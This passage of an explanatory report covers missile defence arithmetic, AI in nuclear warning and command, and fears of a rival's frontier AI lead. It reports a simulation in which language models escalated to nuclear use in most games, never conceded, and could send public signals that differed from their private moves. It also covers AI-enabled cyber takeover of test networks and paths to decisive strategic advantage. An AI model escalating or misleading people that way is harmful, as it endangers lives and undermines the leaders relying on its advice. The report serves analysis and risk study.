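If *d* is 0.3, about 38 of the 54 arrive. To get back to 54, the country has to increase its force from 600 warheads to 857 (600 / 0.7), an increase of 257.

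| Share intercepted (*d*) | Warheads arriving from a force of 600 | Force needed for 54 to arrive | Extra warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 667 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 857 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6,000 | 5,400 |

The table assumes that the defence stops the same share of a larger attack. A real defence has a fixed number of interceptors, and once it has fired them all, every further warhead gets through. Suppose that 60 interceptors can stop 16 warheads, at a little under four shots each. The retaliating country then needs only 16 more warheads in flight to offset the defence. Since 9 per cent of its force survives and works, it has to build about 180 to get those 16.

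The CBO estimates that 60 ground-based interceptors, with silos and radars, would cost about $15 billion to build, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. The retaliating country would spend less than the defender if it could add 180 warheads for under about $83 million each, including the cost of the missiles to carry them. Russia and China do not publish their costs, but Acton and Panda judge that an adversary can add warheads far more cheaply than the United States can add interceptors to stop them.

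The argument is much stronger if there is no first strike. In that case, 18 extra warheads would be enough to use up the interceptors, and adding them would save the country money if each cost less than about $830 million. After a first strike that destroys nine-tenths of the force, the advantage is a tenth as large. In either case, decoys may be cheaper than warheads.

The same numbers explain why Russia and China object to defences that are too small to stop a full attack. If the country launched all 600 warheads first, about 540 would work, and the defence would stop only 3 per cent of them. If the United States struck first, the same 60 interceptors would stop 30 per cent of the retaliation. A limited defence is therefore most useful if its owner strikes first, whether or not the owner intends to.

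### From the 1972 treaty to Putin's speech

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments reduced the limit to one site per country in 1974. Because both countries remained vulnerable to retaliation, neither needed extra missiles to overwhelm a nationwide defence.

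President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in June 2002 to build a defence against smaller nuclear powers. Putin called the decision a mistake, but said at the time that it did not threaten Russia's security.

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented six new weapons in his annual address and said that American defences could not stop them. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reports that he described them as restoring Russia's deterrent after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, and Avangard, a vehicle that separates from its missile at high speed and can then manoeuvre on its way to the target. The two strangest were the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, each powered by its own nuclear reactor.

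The designs support part of Putin's explanation, because a country with hundreds of working ICBMs has little reason to build a torpedo that crosses an ocean unless it fears that the ICBMs will one day fail to get through missile defences. But the speech came nearly sixteen years after the American withdrawal and less than three weeks before a Russian presidential election. The projects were also older than the speech, and Arms Control Wonk's collection *Putin’s wonder weapons* includes a piece on Poseidon from November 2015. Prestige and the interests of weapons designers may have helped to keep the projects going, but the Russian records that could show whether they did are secret.

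Acton and Panda write that, partly in response to the 2018 weapons, the United States put lower-yield warheads on some submarine missiles and began to develop a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its navy.

### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Fuel limits the range of an ordinary cruise missile. Russia's Burevestnik is reportedly powered by a small nuclear reactor, so it could fly thousands of kilometres at low altitude and approach the United States from an unexpected direction. Many radars could not detect it at that height, and midcourse interceptors could not hit it because they work in space. It is slow, however, so aircraft and short-range defences could attack it if they found it.

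The missile has a poor test record. Cole cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people. The test on 21 October 2025 seems to have been its first successful long flight.

In August 2026 two Russian aircraft that track missile flights arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia tests its Burevestnik cruise missile. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (The Insider, 2026) cites a Norwegian analyst who said this might indicate another test, but the aircraft's arrival does not show that a launch followed.

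Poseidon carries a nuclear warhead under water, where no missile defence can reach it. Russia tested it on 29 October 2025. A week later Putin honoured the designers of both weapons and said the weapons were ready for deployment. In July 2026, however, he said that work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The later statement suggests the first was premature.

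Neither weapon obviously needs advanced AI. Burevestnik could follow a route programmed before launch, using satellites or the terrain to check its position, as older cruise missiles do. It would need more autonomy only to react to defences or to circle for hours while waiting for an order.

The Poseidon torpedo needs more autonomy, because radio signals barely penetrate deep water. At 100 km/h, a journey of 7,000 kilometres would take almost three days, and the torpedo would have to navigate and avoid the seabed without help. Conventional navigation software could be enough, because a coastal city does not move. Software that recognised and evaded forces hunting the torpedo would be harder to build. The lack of contact would also make it difficult for a commander to recall the weapon.

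Sarmat may be the most important of the 2018 weapons, because it can carry many warheads. Satellite images suggest it failed four of its first five tests, but images published in November 2026 indicate it may be entering service.

Russian commentators now present Burevestnik as an answer to Golden Dome. Igor Korotchenko, who edits a defence magazine, told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti in August 2026 that the missile could fly beneath orbital interceptors. He is right about the altitude, but Russia developed the missile to counter an earlier defence and was testing it nine years before Trump ordered Golden Dome.

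### China's objections and its missiles

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Golden Dome in May 2025 by accusing the United States of seeking absolute security at other countries' expense and warning of an arms race in space. In a joint statement that month, China and Russia called the programme deeply destabilising.

China has its own interests to protect, and it is also developing missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. American officials have exaggerated too. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said in February 2026 that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space", but the weapons he was referring to cannot stop an ICBM. TWZ reports that a spokesperson later explained that the term covered anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm.

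China is also building weapons that would be hard to intercept. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (Guetlein, 2026) lists hundreds of new solid-fuel ICBMs, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons and a system that sends a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit. That system could attack from the south, while many American warning radars face north. China has also tested AI that helps missiles get past defences.

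China began work on most of these weapons before the United States announced Golden Dome. It displayed its first hypersonic glide weapon, the DF-17, in 2019 and tested the orbital system in 2021. The DF-17 cannot reach the American mainland, so it is a response to defences in Asia. Earlier American defences may have influenced the longer-range weapons, and Golden Dome gives Beijing a reason to continue with them. China also tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, which Perry World House sees as a sign that China's motives remain uncertain. China also has reasons other than missile defence to expand its nuclear forces.

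### The American case for limited defences

Guetlein argues that each new sensor or interceptor increases an attacker's doubt. Even a partial defence can have this effect. Suppose a government wanted to fire three missiles at American command posts, betting that Washington would not start an all-out war over so few. Against a modest defence, the attacker could not count on any of them arriving. It would have to fire dozens, and the attack would no longer look limited. Guetlein also says a shield would "expand decision space", since a president who expected to stop a small attack would feel less pressure to respond at once.

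Supporters can also argue that Russia and China do not need to react to a limited defence. The CBO found that either country's existing forces could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system it examined.

Events after 2002 partly support this view. The United States began placing a small number of interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004, but it still concluded New START with Russia in 2010, and both countries reduced their deployed weapons.

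But in the same period Russia developed Burevestnik and Poseidon, and the United States developed weapons partly to counter them. American missile defence could never have stopped a full Russian attack, but Russian planners were responding, at least in part, to what it might become. While New START limited the number of warheads, Russia's easiest option was to build new kinds of weapons. Since the limits ended in February 2026, it has also been free to deploy more warheads.

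American statements make it harder for Russia and China to believe that the defence will stay small. Guetlein told the Senate in April that American defences should "affordably outpace an adversary's offensive capacity", although in September he spoke of decapitation and rogue states. He also conceded that firing multi-million-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons was "economically untenable" in the long term, so he wants cheaper interceptors. If he succeeds, the cost advantage that now reassures Russia and China will shrink.

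The case for limited defences is therefore strongest against North Korea or a very small attack, and weakest when it assumes that Russia and China will not react. Acton and Panda expect Golden Dome to cause both countries to build up their arsenals "well before" it meaningfully weakens either arsenal. That is likely if Congress pays for large numbers of orbital interceptors, because waiting for proof that they work would be too risky for either government.

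## Less time to decide: AI in warning and command

Supporters of missile defence say it would give a president more time to think during an attack. AI in warning and command systems could do the same, because software sorts sensor data faster than officers can. But a government could also use that speed to launch sooner, and its rivals may prepare for that whether or not it plans to do so.

### The minutes after a launch

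A country under nuclear attack can wait for the warheads to explode and then retaliate, if some of its weapons survive. It can also *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. To do this, it must act quickly, and its leader must trust the sensors.

An ICBM from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away takes about 12. In both cases infrared satellites give the earliest warning. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Governments reveal little about the later steps, so the other durations below are rough assumptions:

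| Minutes | ICBM from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radars confirm it and officers assess it | 6 | 2 |
| Officers reach and brief the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Order goes out and missiles leave | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **12** | **−2** |

The leader has twelve minutes to decide how to respond to the ICBM, but would have to order a response to the submarine's missile two minutes before the briefing ended. If AI halved the time for assessment and briefing, the leader would have 16.5 minutes for the ICBM and 30 seconds for the submarine's missile. Software can do little to shorten the other steps, because a rocket has to climb before satellites can detect it reliably, and launch crews have to check an order before they carry it out.

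A strike from close by mainly threatens leaders, command posts and bombers, because the attacker still does not know where the missile submarines are. The United States faces less of this danger than Russia and China, whose submarines mostly stay near home.

### What the three countries use and plan

American commanders say openly that they want AI but are vague about where they use it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes two heads of US Strategic Command. In October 2024 one said that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and saw potential for integrating conventional and nuclear forces more closely. His successor said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helped interpret vast streams of data, a description that could apply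 equally to missile warning or maintenance records.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the American defence act for the 2025 financial year calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. The rule still allows AI in all the steps before the decision. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, worries that working faster could weaken human oversight of the war plans as well as of the final order. A president with twelve minutes to decide would choose from options that planners had prepared earlier, perhaps using software the president did not know about.

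Russia inherited the best-known automated system, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet version worked. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

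Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic, and it followed fixed rules instead of learning from data as modern AI does. It may still be active in some form. It could make a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it could be dangerous in unusual cases. A single terrorist bomb in Moscow, for example, might set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership at the same moment, leaving the officer in the bunker to work out what had happened. Little is publicly known about AI in Russia's current warning system.

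China's posture is changing the most. The Department of Defense thinks China made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it describes as similar to launch on warning. China added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and has several large radars that can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away. In December 2024 its forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in order to empty their silos before an attack arrived.

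The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds growing Chinese interest in launching a counterstrike on warning of an attack, but no change in China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The two are compatible as long as the warning is correct, but a counterstrike launched on a false warning would be a first strike.

It is less clear how close China is to being able to launch on warning. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles meant for this. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm the loading, though the Pentagon may have other sources. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with malfunctioning lids, a serious fault when missiles have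 to launch within minutes. China also stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so it would have to put warheads on the missiles in its silos before it could launch on warning.

Analysts also disagree about China's safeguards. Before they authorise retaliation, the United States and Russia look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars. The Pentagon says only that China's radars "probably can corroborate" its satellites. Korda reads the Pentagon's description as a sign that China is building a similar system. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that China probably lacks this safeguard. Both could be partly right, because a country can own satellites and radars without requiring both to agree.

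Richter and Tom expect China to look for technical ways to reduce false alarms, because political or procedural checks would slow its response. Their Jamestown Foundation article cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, or missed attacks in a warning system. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. Chinese researchers do know about the risk of false alarms, however, and at least some call for safeguards.

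China may also have had Russian help with its early warning system. According to Baev (2026), Putin named such support as an area of cooperation in 2019.

### How a rival's speed adds to the pressure

Launching on warning can look attractive to a country with a vulnerable force. The country in the earlier example could deliver 54 of its 600 warheads after a first strike. If it could launch 100 of its missiles, with one warhead each, before the strike reached their silos, 90 of those warheads would arrive instead of 9, assuming the same reliability. The total would rise to 135, leaving missile defence aside. Without launching on warning, the country would need a force of 1,500 warheads to deliver 135. A good warning system and a high state of alert would thus substitute for 900 extra warheads.

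This advantage lasts only as long as the warning arrives in time. If a rival deploys faster missiles, moves submarines closer or finds a way to blind the satellites, the total could fall back to 54. Planners could then ask for more satellites and radars, or for more missiles on alert. They could let lower-ranking officers or software launch without waiting for the leader. They could also build the 900 warheads after all. A cautious government might do several of these at once, since it could not be sure which would work.

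Each of these steps could lead the rival to respond. A hundred armed missiles that can be launched within minutes could also be used to strike first, so the rival would have reason to aim more warheads at them and keep more of its own forces ready. China's satellites, radars and silos fit this pattern, but they are not evidence that AI caused it, because fast missiles and vulnerable silos are reason enough to want early warning.

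Fear of a rival's faster decisions may also be exaggerated. Chinese military researchers wrote that AI could let Washington make nuclear decisions in 90 seconds, but that speed would not shorten China's warning of a surprise attack. A government planning such an attack can take months to decide, and the victim's warning time starts only when the missiles are launched. Faster American decisions would matter more in the middle of a crisis. If American satellites detected Chinese missile trucks leaving their garages, for instance, a quick decision could allow a strike before the trucks scattered.

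### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that a warning system detects an ambiguous signal, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The system recognises 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless signals. Those rates sound excellent. But out of ten million such signals, 1,000 would come from attacks and 9,999,000 would be harmless. The system would raise 990 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones:

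chance that an alarm is real = 990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

An alarm from this system would be false ten times out of eleven. The result depends heavily on which part of the system improves:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| System recognises 99.9% of attacks | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 50% |
| A separate sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm | 99% |
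| The same, but the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| Chance of attack before the alarm is 1 in 100 | 91% |

Detecting more attacks means missing fewer, but it does almost nothing to make an alarm more believable. A programme that concentrates on reducing missed attacks, as the Chinese technical writings did, could therefore leave its leaders with alarms they should not trust.

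A second sensor helps a great deal, but only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. If one AI program interprets the data from both the satellites and the radars, a flaw in it can make both checks wrong. CNAS lists three main factors that determine how risky the use of AI is: whether it becomes a single point of failure, what role humans play, and whether it favours attack or defence.

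The last row of the table shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Leaders who already expect an attack will find the same alarm much more convincing. No sensor can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. That estimate depends on a judgement about what the other government wants, and AI has no record of past nuclear wars to learn from.

### The 1983 false alarm and automation bias

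Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre outside Moscow. The alert had the system's highest confidence level, and his instructions were to report it at once. He told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, 2026).

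Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that his report could have led the leadership to order one. Their claim is better founded, because Petrov's superiors would have had to believe the report, and Soviet radars would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. The case still shows how much can depend on one officer's willingness to doubt a machine.

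*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and to stop checking it. Petrov resisted it partly because he understood the satellite system and knew that it could fail. Nazir and Imtiaz ask what an official would do today if an AI system assessed a launch as "94 percent probable" and nobody could reconstruct how it had reached that figure. The official might take the figure as the answer to the calculation above. But it could be only the program's confidence score for identifying a bright spot as a missile. The Soviet system assigned its highest confidence level to the false alarm in 1983.

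Better software can make the problem worse. Suppose an old system produces one false alarm a year, and officers who know its faults pass on one in a hundred. The leader then receives a false alarm once a century. A new system produces one false alarm every ten years, but the officers have come to rely on it and pass on one in ten. The leader still receives a false alarm once a century, but now it comes from a system that everyone considers reliable. Office workers in the Wharton study checked a language model less and less as they used it, which suggests that such a change in habits is realistic, though officers on nuclear duty train much harder against mistakes.

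NTI (2025) reports that its scientific advisers are concerned that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient protection. Kimball agrees in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) and adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. A person would still make the decision, but the software would have limited the choices.

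### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to put language models into invented crises to see what such software might recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

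On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing their actions from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which pushed the move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

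At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The models' mildest move was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times.

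GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it always used them, and it won 75 per cent. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended. It made defeat final but did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not clearly support fears about shorter decision times. Payne also points out that each deadline came with its own scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

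The simulation cannot show how likely governments are to use nuclear weapons. Its rules gave a model that was trying to win a reason to escalate, and they left out much of what deters real leaders. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that struck alone could win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from a second-strike force. The players also had no generals who might object and no families in the target cities.

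Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore overstate his findings when they write that his research "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons.

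The study is more useful as a warning about relying on language models for advice. Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions. But staff officers may ask one to assess an opponent or draft a list of options. His results suggest that the answer could depend on which company's model they use and whether they mention a deadline. A model that seems cautious in routine tests could give very different advice in a crisis.

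### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction. A computer does not factor in that risk unless someone has programmed it to. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argued that leaders could therefore make a threat more credible by handing it over to a machine, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

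The final version of the study reports three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version of the story, people controlled the launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack.

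In a 2023 experiment with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In early 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

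The results for 117 members of Parliament were more mixed. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

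A real government would find such a threat harder to make. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In practice, outsiders cannot see whether a launch program is running or whether someone can still override it, and a leader would have strong reason to bluff. Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points in the 2023 survey, and a leader who shares that fear may not want an automated system. The members of Parliament, however, saw no greater risk of an accident.

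The 2023 survey also provides some evidence on whether automation would contribute to an arms race. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on either. This may be partly because any nuclear threat from Russia already alarmed respondents so much that automation could add little. The survey also cannot show what a defence ministry would order after living with such a system for years.

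Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, that the United States needs its own dead hand, an automated defence system. They reason that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president too little time to respond. The table of minutes supports their claim that time is short. But the United States already has submarines at sea that could retaliate later, so the larger problem is getting an order to them after an attack on Washington. More robust communications and a clear line of succession would help, without giving a machine the power to launch.

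### When AI could lengthen decision time

Most advocates of AI in nuclear command want something much more limited than a dead hand. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI tools were appropriate across almost the whole system, but not for authorising the release of nuclear weapons without human supervision. In a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, a sceptic summarised the advocates' argument that AI can find a signal in noisy data faster than people can and offer a president a list of possible responses.

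The false-alarm example supports part of this case. If AI cut the rate of false alarms by 90 percent, half of all alarms would be real instead of one in eleven. AI could also examine a country's own command network for weaknesses before an enemy found them. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI helps less with warning when the opponent has a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. By that reasoning, AI would help the United States more in watching Russia than in watching China.

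AI gives a leader more time to decide only if the government leaves the saved minutes for the decision. In the ICBM example, halving the time for assessment and briefing gave the leader another four and a half minutes. A government could instead set an earlier deadline for the decision, for instance to ensure that its missiles left before the first warheads arrived, and the leader would gain no time.

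The rest of the system must also keep working when the AI software fails. That requires separate programs for satellites and radars, officers who can see the raw data, and regular exercises in which the AI is wrong. The software must also resist deception. AI Frontiers notes that protecting AI systems from manipulated inputs has proved very difficult, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to feed false data into a nuclear warning system.

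Nazir and Imtiaz describe a design called "default-to-delay", in which unusual data slow the system down instead of triggering a faster alert. In 1983 such a system might have held back the alarm about five missiles until radars could check it, as Petrov in effect did. But an attacker could exploit the delay by creating strange signals just before a real strike. A country with submarines safely at sea could accept that risk because it could still retaliate afterward, but one that relied on launching a hundred silo missiles before they were hit could lose most of them during the delay.

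## Fear of a rival's lead in advanced AI

A government can prepare separately for better search, better missile defence and faster command. It is harder to prepare for a rival whose *frontier AI* is so good at research that it can invent new ways to disarm other countries faster than they can respond. A government that believes this is possible will worry about the rival's AI laboratories as well as its missiles.

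### How a lead could undo a deterrent

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They define *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they describe two advantages it could bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid by cyberattack, but the rival would still have a working nuclear deterrent. A country with a "strategic monopoly", which other writers call a *decisive strategic advantage*, could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

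A country with a lead in advanced AI might become able to prevent nuclear retaliation. It might design a missile defence that could stop every warhead that survived a first strike, break into its rival's command network to block launch orders, or combine intelligence well enough to locate every submarine and missile truck. AI Frontiers argues that AI-assisted research could also cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. That would reduce the Congressional Budget Office's $743 billion estimate for orbital interceptors to about $74 billion. The rival would need similar AI to make its countermeasures cheaper too.

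For any of this to happen, a small lead in AI has to grow. The leading country then has to use it to build weapons that work against nearly all of a rival's nuclear force before the rival catches up.

### Whether a small lead can grow

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to advance through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with progress this fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" militarily, even against nuclear deterrents (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

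Suppose the leader in AI is six months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. In the six months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 60 months at the old speed. If research only doubles in speed, the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress. In both cases the follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but the leader gets more done in those six months than it would have before.

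Evidence from 2026 is closer to a doubling in the pace of AI progress than to a tenfold increase. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed about 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that its own progress had not significantly sped up. AI is helping with research at some companies, but people still run that research.

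In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a short lead would let one country dominate another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.) They suggest that a country with the thirtieth generation of a technology might dominate one with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth. Catching up is also easier than leading, partly because followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models.

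### Whether better AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI is improving quickly at breaking into computer networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. But in the December test the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

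A nuclear command system is harder to attack than a company. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that governments can physically separate such systems from outside networks. He also considers more speculative attacks, such as tiny drones that jam missile launch mechanisms, but thinks these attacks would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

The time needed to build weapons slows both attacker and defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A country that discovered a flaw in its deterrent might therefore be unable to fix it in time. But the attacker would also have to build, test and deploy its new weapons, and AI can speed up design more easily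 than construction.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even if the attacker had superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that people speculating about this may resemble gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think disarmament is likely. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits how far even technologically powerful states can impose their wishes. If deterrence holds, a country could win the AI competition and still be unable to dictate to Russia or China.

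### The gaps in models and computing power

The United States leads China in AI models by months rather than years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The estimate is rough and predates both countries' newest models.

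The gap in computing power looks much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares individual sites rather than national totals. Computing power would matter more if AI did the research, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. A country with the same model as its rival but 7 per cent of the chips could run 7 copies for every 100 its rival ran.

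A country could therefore catch up in models by stealing them, even if its research still lagged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a major state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A Chinese agency that stole an American model could run it on China's large supply of chips, though China has fewer than the United States. Russia would gain the least from such a theft because it has no frontier AI company and limited access to advanced chips.

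### What a state might do if it expects to fall behind

In a nuclear standoff, a government can usually afford to wait, because its second-strike force protects it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the loss from attempting it. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, an attacker needs a prize worth about 22 when its chance of success is 90 per cent, and 1,000 when its chance is 10 per cent. The necessary prize grows without limit as a reliable second-strike force pushes the chance of success towards zero.

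In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting offers no protection, because the winner completely dominates the loser, which cannot retaliate. Each side therefore has a reason to move first, even if the race is dangerous for both. But the model assumes that AGI defeats nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute. If the loser could still destroy several of the winner's cities, it would have much less reason to panic.

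Governments are already trying to speed up their own AI development. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has spoken of the risk of not being first, and Xi has called for self-reliance in chips. Commercial motives would push the United States and China to do this anyway, so these efforts do not show how much either country fears the other's lead.

There is also some evidence of attempts to take a rival's technology. The Pentagon believes that smugglers have supplied American chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have accused competitors of training on their models' answers. Neither amounts to stealing a complete frontier model. The United States openly tries to slow China through export controls, but Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened them, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

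The public record contains no confirmed case of sabotage against a rival's frontier AI. In April 2025, *Refining MAIM* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked why governments were not already using threats or sabotage, apart from export controls, to stop AI progress. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Secret sabotage might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

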